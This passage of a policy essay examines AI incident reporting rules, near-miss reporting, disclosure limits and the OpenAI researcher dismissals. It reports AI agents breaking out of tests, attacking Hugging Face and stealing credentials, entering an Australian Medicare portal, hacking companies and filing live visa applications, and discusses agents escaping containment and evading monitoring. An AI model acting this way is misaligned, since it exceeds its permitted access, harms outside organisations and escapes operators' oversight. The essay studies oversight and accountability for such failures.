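The Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the Act on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks, having found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, says the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since. That it still has to ask for the number of incidents suggests the companies' first reports contained little information. As of October, the Commission had not found any breach of the Act, according to Hardwareluxx's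 *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

### The rules side by side

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). American states began to follow that autumn. The table compares the EU's rules with the main American ones.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Who may read it |
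|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Those authorities, in confidence |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | State officials, who can pass it to the federal government; the public gets a yearly anonymised summary |
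| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | State officials; the office publishes a yearly report |
| White House request, October 2026 | AI developers | An incident involving their models | Immediately | Federal officials, through a process still in design that month | Not yet settled |
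| Federal voluntary practices, October 2026 | Developers that choose to | A "control incident" or near miss | None that binds | The standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA | Those agencies |

Illinois will also have a 72-hour limit from 2027, with essentially the same definition of an incident. New York's developers will have to report incidents five times as fast as California's, but they will have hardly any more incidents to report. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face doesn't count as an incident in California, developers probably won't have to report it in New York either.

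Some state laws also restrict what a state may share from developers' assessments of their internal AI use. Arnold and Llerena criticise these restrictions. A state agency may lack the expertise to judge a threat to national security, and the federal agencies that have it might never see the assessments. The EU can share confidential information with other governments with which it has a confidentiality agreement.

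### What Washington has asked for

Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires companies to report that their agents have broken out of a test. The government began asking for such reports in October 2026, just after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form failed to load. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way for them to do so.

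Unless the law lets the task force require disclosure, "must disclose" is only a request, though a company that does business with the government would be unwise to refuse.

The voluntary practices, which three federal agencies published in the same month, are more precise. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and thereby compromises the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. It isn't primarily a control incident if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, for example by hiding instructions in a web page.

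Whether the failed break-in described at the start of this reference counts as an incident depends on the definition. California's law probably wouldn't cover this near miss, since it did no harm. But it could be a full incident under the federal guidance, because an agent that attacks another organisation's server during a routine task may well have overridden its operator's controls. The federal guidance has the broadest definition, although developers don't have to follow it.

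### The Medicare breach

OpenAI also had to disclose a breach to the Australian government. One of its agents had got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering this to tell the government, and then did so by emailing an inbox for the general public. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before its internal investigation finished.

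In the Hugging Face case, most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew and chose to wait a month, which is twice California's limit and about ten times New York's. A deadline would have helped there if the law had covered the breach.

As OpenAI's explanation for the delay suggests, a company that reports immediately may get important facts wrong. Reporting in two stages would solve most of this problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law could require a simple notice first and the details later when a full report would interfere with containing an incident. OpenAI could have told Australia on the first day which portal its agent had entered, then explained a month later how it got in.

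Press accounts of the Australian review that followed differ on whether reporting will become compulsory or the government will only consider requiring it. Only a legal requirement would give Australia a firm claim to prompt notice of the next breach.

Other companies have also been slow. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. As at Hugging Face, most of that delay came before the developer knew about the incident.

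### What incident counts leave out

It is tempting to use the number of reported incidents as a measure of how dangerous AI is, or of which developer is safest. The number depends on how often people use the systems, how often the systems fail, and how many failures somebody notices and reports. If N is the number of runs, r the rate of incidents per run and d the share that get reported, the expected count is

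N × r × d.

Suppose developer A runs its agents 100,000 times and has 20 incidents, of which it reports 90%. Developer B has 10 incidents in 10,000 runs and reports 30%. A publishes 18 incidents and B publishes 3, so B looks six times as safe. But B's agents have one incident per 1,000 runs and A's have one per 5,000, so B's incident rate is five times as high. If B then improved its monitoring and also reported 90%, its published count would rise from 3 to 9 without any change in its agents.

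After the Hugging Face attack, and apparently because of it, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. The review therefore raised its total of known cases by three.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The 20 visa applications could be one incident or 20, and the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes the EU's draft guidelines on high-risk systems for assuming a single system failing on a single occasion. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another until prices rose, without any agreement to raise them. A company that looked only at its own algorithm might find nothing to report.

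Incident counts would be more informative if published with the number of runs, the severity of each incident and how it was detected. The public would still need some assurance that developers had looked equally hard for incidents, which outside evaluators could help provide.

### Should developers have to report near misses?

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

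The United crew's mistake shows why reporting near misses is useful, because it had harmed nobody and contained almost everything another airline needed to know. Near misses are also usually more common than accidents, so they can reveal a pattern before anyone is hurt. GovAI recommends requiring developers to report them. Hennis explains that the EU's Code of Practice mentions near misses three times, including as a reason for a developer to reassess its safety framework, but requires reports only of serious incidents. The AI Act itself doesn't mention near misses.

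One objection is that regulators would receive more trivial reports than they could handle. Suppose five developers each report 400 near misses a year, an agency can investigate 200 of the 2,000, and 10 of them reveal a flaw that could cause a disaster. If the agency picks cases at random, it will find one of the ten on average. If a short standard form lets it rank the reports so that eight of the ten are in the top 200, it will find eight. The objection is therefore a reasonable one against requiring developers to send in everything, but it is much weaker against requiring them to answer a few well-chosen questions. Arnold and Llerena would also let developers combine and anonymise some reports, which would further reduce the work.

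A more serious worry is that compulsory reporting could discourage developers from looking for problems. A developer can't report a near miss it never noticed, and a badly designed law would reward it for not noticing. Arnold and Llerena think minimum standards for risk assessments can prevent this. Rules on which logs developers must keep would also help, because investigators could later use them to see what a careful developer would have found.

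Candour may also be expensive. Hoefer points out that a frank account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Let e be what a developer expects to lose by reporting a near miss, q the chance that the truth would come out anyway, and L what it would lose if caught hiding it. A developer that cares only about money reports when

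e < q × L.

If reporting an incident would cost a developer $3 million in lawsuits and bad publicity, and staying silent carries a 10% chance of exposure that would cost $20 million, silence costs $2 million on average and the developer stays silent. A safe harbour, meaning legal protection for those who report promptly and honestly, might reduce the cost of reporting to $1 million, making it cheaper than silence. Raising the chance of exposure above 15% would also make reporting cheaper, even without a safe harbour. GovAI wants to pilot safe harbours and improve investigators' ability to trace an agent to its developer, which would raise the chance of exposure.

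### What aviation does differently

The Dulles crash helped lead to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the American space agency NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report close calls. NASA removes details that could identify the reporters, and anyone can search the database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system but doesn't receive the reporters' names. The FAA had first tried to collect reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to admit their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences.

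If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine her or suspend her licence for it. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately and publishes what it finds, but plaintiffs can't use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so they have to prove their case with other evidence.

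An AI reporting system could borrow much of this. A body with no power to punish would receive reports of near misses, publish them without names and leave serious incidents to independent investigators. But anonymity would be harder to preserve, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a description of the model and the task might be enough to identify the company. In aviation, thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report about a misread chart could come from almost any of them.

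Aviation's protection also applies mainly to individuals, whose careers are at stake. An engineer at an AI developer is in a similar position and probably deserves the same protection. It is less obvious that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars does. A law could protect the engineer fully but only reduce the company's fine, and withdraw the reduction if the company had ignored the same failure before.

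### Public databases and talks between governments

Volunteers and researchers have built public records of AI incidents without waiting for laws to require reporting. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors organise the reports, which come mostly from news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers reports of AI incidents from the news. The monitor also records "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm.

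These databases help people notice patterns and find examples, but they mostly contain incidents that somebody has already made public, and they miss failures that a developer keeps to itself. GovAI observes that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research or because developers, victims or government evaluators disclosed them.

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, lists 29 items that an incident report can cover, such as the kind of harm and the system involved. If several countries used the same list, a regulator in one could compare its reports with those from another. Christoph (2026) notes in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that the Commission's draft guidance on incidents is meant to align with both the framework and the monitor.

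Governments are also setting up their own channels. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced an AI-incident channel with China. In its statement the next day, China referred more broadly to an AI dialogue between the two countries.

The Chernobyl accident suggests why such a channel might be useful. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had admitted the accident. Later that year, states adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others promptly if radiation from an accident could reach them. Hugging Face, like the Swedes, discovered someone else's accident from its effects. But the Soviet government knew about Chernobyl, while a government today may know nothing about a failure inside a private company. Until companies have to report such failures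 to their governments, an incident channel can carry only what companies choose to disclose.

### Whom are these duties owed to?

A report may be owed to someone other than the party that receives it. A guardian may have to file accounts with a court, for instance, but she owes careful management to the child whose money it is. Each rule on reporting AI incidents likewise raises the question of who is owed the report.

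**The regulator** is the obvious candidate for holding the claim to incident reports in the EU and California, since the law names it as the recipient. It also decides whether to pursue a late report, so the claim belongs to it under the choice theory of rights. The EU's complaints system fits this reading. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the public complaints tool excludes the duties of general-purpose model developers, which include reporting serious incidents. Companies that build products on those models have a separate channel, and employees can report violations anonymously, but ordinary citizens have neither option.

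**Other developers** have no right to incident information under the rules in the table, but they may be able to do the most with a report, as Anthropic's review of its own tests suggests. GovAI wants regulators to ensure lessons reach the whole industry. That would give developers a source of information, but not necessarily a right to get it from one another.

**Those harmed** have the strongest moral claim to see the reports. Hugging Face needed to know whose agents had taken its credentials, and Australia needed to know which portal to check. But under the rules in the table, reports go to authorities, not victims. Data-protection laws may require a warning if personal data leak, but most of the reported attacks didn't expose any. American computer crime law is also of little use to victims because it requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to establish when an agent acted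 on its own.

**The public** is who these laws mainly exist to protect, so on the interest theory one could say that developers owe it the reports, even though officials receive them. But the laws give people little they can demand. Californians will get anonymised summaries from January 2027. Fischer and Presta found no breakout that clearly met the state's threshold, so the first summary could be accurate and still leave out the attack on Hugging Face.

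## When do secrecy, security and ownership limit the claim?

California will publish only summaries of incident reports, and some of what officials leave out would be dangerous or unfair to publish. For example, an exact account of how an agent escaped its test environment might help someone build an agent that escapes on purpose. Developers can also object that publication would expose their users, give away their property or put them at a disadvantage for being honest.

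### Attackers, users and candour

Publication can't be undone. Once a working attack method is online, a fix protects only the people who install it, and an attacker needs to find just one who hasn't. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that leaked evaluation results, even without a method, could steer malicious people towards research they wouldn't have thought promising. Detailed evaluation methods are riskier still, because testers often need special steps to get a model to show a dangerous ability, and the same steps would work for a criminal.

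This is a strong reason not to publish everything at once, but it doesn't justify telling nobody. Suppose that four other developers have the same flaw, that an attack exploiting it would do $1 billion of damage, and that each developer needs a month to fix it.

| What the first developer does | Chance of an attack | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 10% over the next year | $100 million |
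| Publishes everything today | 20% before the others have fixed the flaw | $200 million |
| Tells the other four in confidence and publishes a month later | 2% before the others have fixed the flaw | $20 million |

The figures are invented, but people who find flaws in ordinary software often tell the maker privately and publish later for the same reason. Waiting helps less when people have already downloaded a flawed model, because the developer can't fix their copies. Some details might then have to stay secret for years.

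Users have their own interest in secrecy. Someone who told a chatbot about her illness didn't cause the incident involving her conversation, and removing her name may not be enough to hide her identity. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that 87% of Americans probably had a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth. But a developer can usually describe what its system did without quoting the conversation, and an incident during a test may not involve any users. The privacy interest also belongs to the user, so a developer can't use it as a reason to withhold her own conversation if she wants it published.

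As Hoefer pointed out, a frank incident report can help people sue the developer, so a right to see such reports could lead developers to put almost nothing in them. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that the state's attorney general said 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". A cautious lawyer at another developer might respond by telling staff to put less in writing. However, this risk is mainly a reason to restrict how courts and regulators use the reports, as aviation does, and only secondarily a reason to stop people reading them. It also applies less to automatic logs, because staff don't write them.

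### Does a developer owe anyone its knowledge?

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to hide. It stops being a trade secret once it is published. An incident record can contain one. For example, if a developer spent $50 million on a containment method that failed, a rival who read why it failed could avoid wasting the same amount.

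American law treats trade secrets as property, but the government can still disclose them in some circumstances. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a chemical company challenged a law that let a federal agency disclose health and safety data about its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential, but not for disclosing data that Monsanto submitted after the law gave notice that the agency could do so. A legislature could probably give AI developers the same kind of notice.

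Libertarians make the more basic objection that a developer has a duty not to harm other people, but no duty to share its knowledge with them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines a medical researcher who makes a new drug and sells it only on his own terms. Nozick thinks the researcher doesn't make sick people worse off, since they wouldn't have had the drug without him. A developer could similarly say that it will pay for any damage its models do, but that its records and research come from its own work. Nozick also compared taxes on earnings to forced labour, and requiring engineers to write reports for strangers seems even closer to forced labour than taxation does.

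This is a good argument against part of what the public might claim. A developer that invents a better safety technique is a lot like Nozick's researcher, because people without the technique are no worse off than if the company had never existed. But people exposed to a flaw in the company's own system are worse off, because the system wouldn't exist without the company. Someone who digs a pit beside a path has to fence it or warn walkers as part of his duty not to harm them, and the walkers needn't show that they own his knowledge of where it is.

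A company may not have the money to pay for a disaster, and it can't compensate the dead, so a strict libertarian can't simply reply that paying for the damage afterwards is enough. Nozick himself accepted that people may ban some activities that merely risk harming them if they compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. A duty to disclose interferes with a developer much less than a ban would. His theory is therefore compatible with a developer's duty to warn people about its own systems, though not with a general right to a company's research. Defending such a right would require something like Raz's view that other people's interests can create positive duties.

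### Outside the right, or outweighed?

In an example by Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to keep warm. The hiker does the right thing, but most people think he should pay for the furniture. The owner's right covered the furniture, but the hiker's need to survive outweighed that right. If he had only admired the cabin from the path, he would owe nothing, because the owner's right doesn't cover the view.

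Some reasons for secrecy limit what the public's right to incident data covers, while others only outweigh the right for a time. The right doesn't cover a user's account of her illness, so a developer that removes it owes the public nothing. The right exists so that the public can learn the technical causes of serious failures, but the danger of copycat attacks may outweigh it for a while. To tell these cases apart, we can ask whether the public would be entitled to the information if the reason for secrecy went away. The public is entitled to the details of a flaw once every developer has fixed it, but it wouldn't be entitled to the user's messages even if she stopped minding.

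A developer that withholds something the right covers still has duties to the people denied it. It should say what kind of material it has withheld and why, because otherwise nobody could judge whether the reason was good or notice when it no longer applied. It should also withhold no more than the reason requires, so if only 10 lines of code in a 40-page report are dangerous, it should remove those lines and release the rest.

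Those harmed by a delay in disclosing a flaw should sometimes receive compensation. Suppose a two-month delay protects millions of people while developers fix a flaw, but a clinic that would have switched the system off loses $300,000 in a break-in during that time. Even if the delay was right, the developer, or a fund that all developers pay into, should cover the loss because the clinic bore that cost for everyone else's safety.

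Some philosophers, including John Oberdiek, think that a fully specified right already contains its exceptions, so nothing outweighs it. On that view, the cabin owner never had a right that excluded the hiker, and we need a separate principle to explain why the hiker should pay. This makes little practical difference as long as the clinic still gets its $300,000 under that principle. But a company could call every exception part of the right's definition and conclude that it owes no one an explanation.

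### Three requests and four kinds of reader

Courts in Germany, Canada and elsewhere use a proportionality test to decide whether a government may restrict a right. Applied to a developer that wants to withhold information, the test would ask:

1. Does secrecy serve a legitimate aim?
2. Would secrecy actually help to achieve it?
3. Could the developer achieve it with less secrecy, for example by removing a passage, waiting, or showing the record to fewer people?
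4. Is the harm that secrecy prevents greater than the loss to the people who can't see the information?

The developer should have to make the case, since nobody else has seen the record. The table shows roughly how three requests would fare.

| Request | The public | Other developers | A regulator | A vetted evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That an incident happened, and how serious it was | Release, with a short delay if an attack is still going on | Release | Release at once | Release at once |
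| Its technical cause | Release a summary now and the details after a fix | Release what they need to find and fix the same flaw | Release in full, in confidence | Release in full, with the logs |
| Model internals | Withhold | Withhold | Allow inspection of what an investigation needs | Allow supervised access to what the question needs |

A developer would rarely have a good reason to hide that a serious incident happened. Knowing that an agent broke into a server and took credentials is of almost no use to an attacker, and protecting the company from embarrassment isn't a legitimate aim. The victim may have a better reason for secrecy, such as not wanting to reveal weak defences, but the developer can usually leave out the victim's name.

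The technical cause is a harder case because its usefulness depends on who reads it. Another developer can search its own systems for the flaw. Most members of the public can't use the exact commands, but they can act on a summary, such as by no longer using a product or asking their hospital whether it uses it. An evaluator needs the logs as well as the developer's explanation, because the explanation may be wrong.

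Model internals include the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards, and no later fix would help. Public release therefore clearly fails the last step of the test. Rivals would get what the developer paid to build, usually without learning anything they need to protect people.

Evaluators are in a different position, and denying them all access to even the most valuable secrets could be a mistake. Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes model architecture, meaning a model's basic design. Some AI workers worry that new architectures will let models reason for longer while writing down less of it, which would make misbehaviour harder to catch. A model's design is therefore part of the evidence about whether people can still monitor it. A developer could tell evaluators how much reasoning the model does between written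 steps and let them test the effect, without sharing the full design. A developer that withheld even that would fail the third step.

### What can governments tell one another?

A government that receives an incident report then has to decide whether to pass it on. Thurnherr proposed two questions for the UK and US AI institutes to ask before sharing information with similar bodies abroad. Could the information be proprietary? And if it leaked, could it advance AI capabilities or threaten national security? Her answers produce three groups:

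| Default | Information |
|---|---|
| Share | Lessons in running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early safety research, risk forecasts, detailed evaluation methods, evaluation results once a model is out |
| Don't share with the whole network | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier developers, results from before a model's release, access to unreleased models, proprietary details such as weights |

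Under this scheme, the institutes would agree on what an incident is but wouldn't routinely send one another full reports of incidents at their leading companies. Thurnherr allows that they could share less detailed reports, or share more with a trusted ally. That roughly matches the difference between the first two rows of the earlier table. But she asks what would benefit the UK and US institutes, not what people in other countries might be owed, so her scheme is likely to recommend too little sharing from those people's point of view.

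Her fear of leaks is reasonable. If ten institutes each had a 2% chance a year of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. She also fears that companies would stop cooperating with an institute that passed on their secrets, though she notes that this would matter less if governments could compel them to cooperate. A government that could pass a law requiring cooperation can't treat the companies' reluctance as a permanent limit on anyone's right.

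In 2025, Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security. The American one became CAISI, which is industry's main contact in the US government for testing and also assesses foreign models. Their access to OpenAI's models rested on voluntary agreements that year, so Thurnherr's worry about trust still applies to them. It applies less to the EU's AI Office, which can legally require access. The institutes' network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which suggests a focus on how to evaluate models. In that area, Thurnherr would share standards by default but decide case by case whether to share detailed methods.

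China isn't a member of that network, and sharing with a rival is riskier than sharing with an ally. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four dangers. Joint safety work could:

- advance dangerous capabilities everywhere
- help the rival catch up
- expose sensitive information
- give somebody a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software

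They conclude that cooperation may be particularly suitable for research on verification, meaning ways to check what another party is doing with its AI, and for shared protocols on handling AI systems safely.

In the early 1960s, the United States set a precedent for sharing safety knowledge without revealing weapons secrets when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive details of the weapons, and that both sides wanted to avoid an accident.

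CAISI is an awkward partner because it also assesses Chinese models as possible security risks. The incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 may be a better place to start. A warning that an agent was attacking hospitals, with a description of how to recognise it, could save lives in a rival country while revealing very little about the model. Evaluation results for chemical or biological weapons would be much riskier to share, since even the questions can contain sensitive information.

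### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees sometimes know things that regulators and evaluators haven't thought to ask about. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives, which says that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The letter cites a New York Times report that executives replied testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. An outside evaluator would have wanted to hear the employees' warning, but an employer also has good reason to control what its staff tell outsiders. A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to satisfy both interests.

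OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reports that the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt after a news story about the design of its Astra model. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him on contract for the Hugging Face investigation. Security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal.

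OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. In a later statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described publicly. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. It told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

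The three safety researchers OpenAI fired all deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and never put this in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. The proposal asked companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor.

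Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her that it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that she had been given access for recruitment work, had asked for it to be removed, and, when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it within minutes. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

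OpenAI's public statements don't specify what any of the three researchers disclosed, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The House Democrats asked the company what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to dismiss them. OpenAI could say whether the material was a design document, an incident log or a policy proposal without revealing its contents. The researchers have already discussed their cases in public, which weakens privacy as a reason for OpenAI's silence. The disappearing messages do little to show which account is right, because deleting messages protects secrets if a phone is stolen but also removes evidence that might have cleared the sender.

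OpenAI's concern about leaks has some basis. In October, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom it accuses of hiding a recording device in a meeting room that executives used, according to UA.News' *Працівники OpenAI роками попереджали про прогалини в безпеці*, which relays a report by NDTV. The accusation is unproven, but a company would struggle to keep any secrets if every employee could decide alone which ones to share.

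Even if the public has a right to some information, that right alone doesn't permit an employee to disclose it. A bank clerk can't take money from the till to pay a customer whom the bank owes. But when silence could lead to deaths and the employer has ignored the problem, an employee seems justified in disclosing information if she has tried the internal channels or has good reason to think they won't work, reveals no more than necessary, and chooses a recipient who can act on the information and keep it safe. On Balesni's account, sharing a cleaned-up proposal with a safety researcher would easily meet the last two conditions, and he says he also had permission. Sending a journalist the full design of an unreleased model would probably fail both.

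California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, so an engineer might be safer reporting to a prosecutor than to an evaluator working on site. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, and that a research leader told staff the company "strongly agreed" with their recommendations. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, while OpenAI says that many of its researchers already work productively with them.

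Apollo's terms with OpenAI are clearer, but they don't let unapproved employees raise a problem in confidence. A better rule would let any employee report a safety problem to an embedded evaluator in confidence, and let the company punish her only for revealing secrets the report didn't need. Under that rule, OpenAI could still have investigated the suspected leak, and Korbak would have known before he picked up his phone what he was allowed to do.

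## Who could enforce such a right, and would regulation do as well without it?

A rule that protects employees who speak to evaluators doesn't have to mention any right of the public. A legislature could adopt it because it expects the rule to reduce disasters, and could require outside tests and incident reports for the same reason. If such laws work, a collective right may look unnecessary.

### The case for doing without a right

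A critic can argue that regulating AI doesn't require a collective right. Restaurants have to let health inspectors into their kitchens because inspections prevent food poisoning, and the inspections wouldn't be more thorough if diners had a collective right to them. By the same reasoning, if AI testing and reporting reduce harm, a regulator should require them without first working out whether ten million strangers can hold a right together or what happens to the right when some of them die. The European Commission can already demand access to a model without answering either question.

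A regulator can also employ specialists, whereas a judge may see one AI case in a career. It can set a single standard, while lawsuits in 20 countries might produce 20 different ones, and it can drop a rule that doesn't work. If reporting every near miss cost developers $50 million a year and prevented only $40 million of damage, a regulator concerned with harm would narrow the requirement, but people with a right to the reports might go to court to keep the full requirement.

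The critic can accept that a legal right to sue AI developers would be useful and still deny that the public has a moral right to evaluation access and incident data. The American False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of the money recovered. Congress allows this because private people catch fraud that officials miss, and they need not be victims of the fraud. A law could let researchers sue AI developers for the same reason, even if the developers had not wronged them.

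### What would a right add?

In *The Nature and Value of Rights* (1970), Joel Feinberg imagined Nowheresville, a place where people are kind and mostly do their duty but have no idea that anyone can claim anything from anyone else. Its residents could have an excellent AI regulator. If that regulator quietly excused a developer from testing, they could think the decision unwise, but it wouldn't occur to them that anybody owed them the test.

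If a developer owes the public the test, the regulator enforces that duty on the public's behalf. It would have to answer to the public for waiving the test, much as a lawyer has to answer to her client for settling a case. A good statute can provide some of this accountability by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons. The right explains why the public should get those reasons, and why it has a grievance in a country whose statute doesn't require them.

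A right's resistance to being traded away is a more doubtful benefit. In the earlier example, the collective right of ten million people disappeared if the cost of disclosure tripled, and a regulator weighing the same costs and benefits would also drop the disclosure requirement. So when costs are ordinary, such a right protects people hardly any better than good policy does.

A right does better against irrelevant reasons. Suppose that disclosure is worth 5 million dollars to the public and costs the developer 2 million, but a foreign government offers trade concessions worth 10 million if the regulator leaves the developer alone. An official who only adds up benefits should accept. On Raz's theory, a duty excludes some of the reasons against doing what it requires, so they don't count however large they are. A defender of the right could argue that the trade offer is one of these, since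 it has nothing to do with the burden of disclosure. A critic may reply that the concessions could pay for hospitals, and I think that reply has some force under any theory of rights, but most people would expect a government to have a better reason than trade concessions for giving up something it held for others.

A right might also add to the available remedies. Regulators usually punish a breach with a fine, which goes to the treasury, whereas someone with a claim can ask a court for the access or data itself. Whether that is much of an advantage depends on who can bring the claim and how quickly a court will hear it, and three existing bodies of law give some evidence.

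### Aarhus

Pollution often harms many people slightly, so environmental lawyers faced this problem long before AI developers did. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 now has 48 parties, as Carol Day notes in *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*. Article 1, in the treaty text kept by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, requires each party to guarantee access to information, public participation in decisions and access to justice, to help protect the right of "every person of present and future generations" to live in an adequate environment.

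Anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and the authority normally has a month to answer. It can refuse on certain grounds, including commercial confidentiality, but the person can challenge the refusal before a court or another independent body. Environmental groups that meet their country's requirements can challenge some decisions without showing that one of their members is personally affected. These rights are all procedural, so someone who wins may get a document or a new decision, but winning doesn't itself guarantee that the environment will be cleaned up.

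They can also be hard to use. People who want to challenge an EU decision in court usually have to show that it concerns them directly and individually, which few can do when a decision affects everybody. Under the EU's Aarhus Regulation, a group can instead ask the institution to review its own decision and then sue if it refuses. Antidote Europe did this after the European Commission renewed its approval of the weedkiller glyphosate in 2023. The EU's General Court rejected the challenge on 4 November 2026, the latest in a line of such failures, according to European Law Blog's *A Toxic Relationship?*. The group had to raise substantial doubts about the Commission's assessment. A similar rule for AI would be even harder to meet, because the evidence for such doubts would often be in the developer's logs.

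Delay can defeat a claim as thoroughly as a high burden of proof. ÖKOBÜRO's *Aarhus-Konvention* (2026) reports that some Austrian provinces allow the shooting of strictly protected animals through regulations that expire before a court can rule on them. ÖKOBÜRO, an alliance of environmental groups, helped start the European Commission's case against Austria over access to courts, which has run since 2014. An evaluator refused access to a model a week before its release would also struggle to get a ruling in time.

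The convention also has a committee that hears complaints from the public. It is meant to help countries comply and can't force them to. It found that environmental lawsuits in the United Kingdom cost too much, but Day reports that the British government refused to endorse that finding in November 2025.

### The Swiss women's case

Human rights courts have generally refused to hear an *actio popularis*, a complaint that someone brings on the public's behalf without being a victim. Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, an association of older Swiss women, came close to bringing one when it and four individual women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Older women are especially likely to die in heatwaves.

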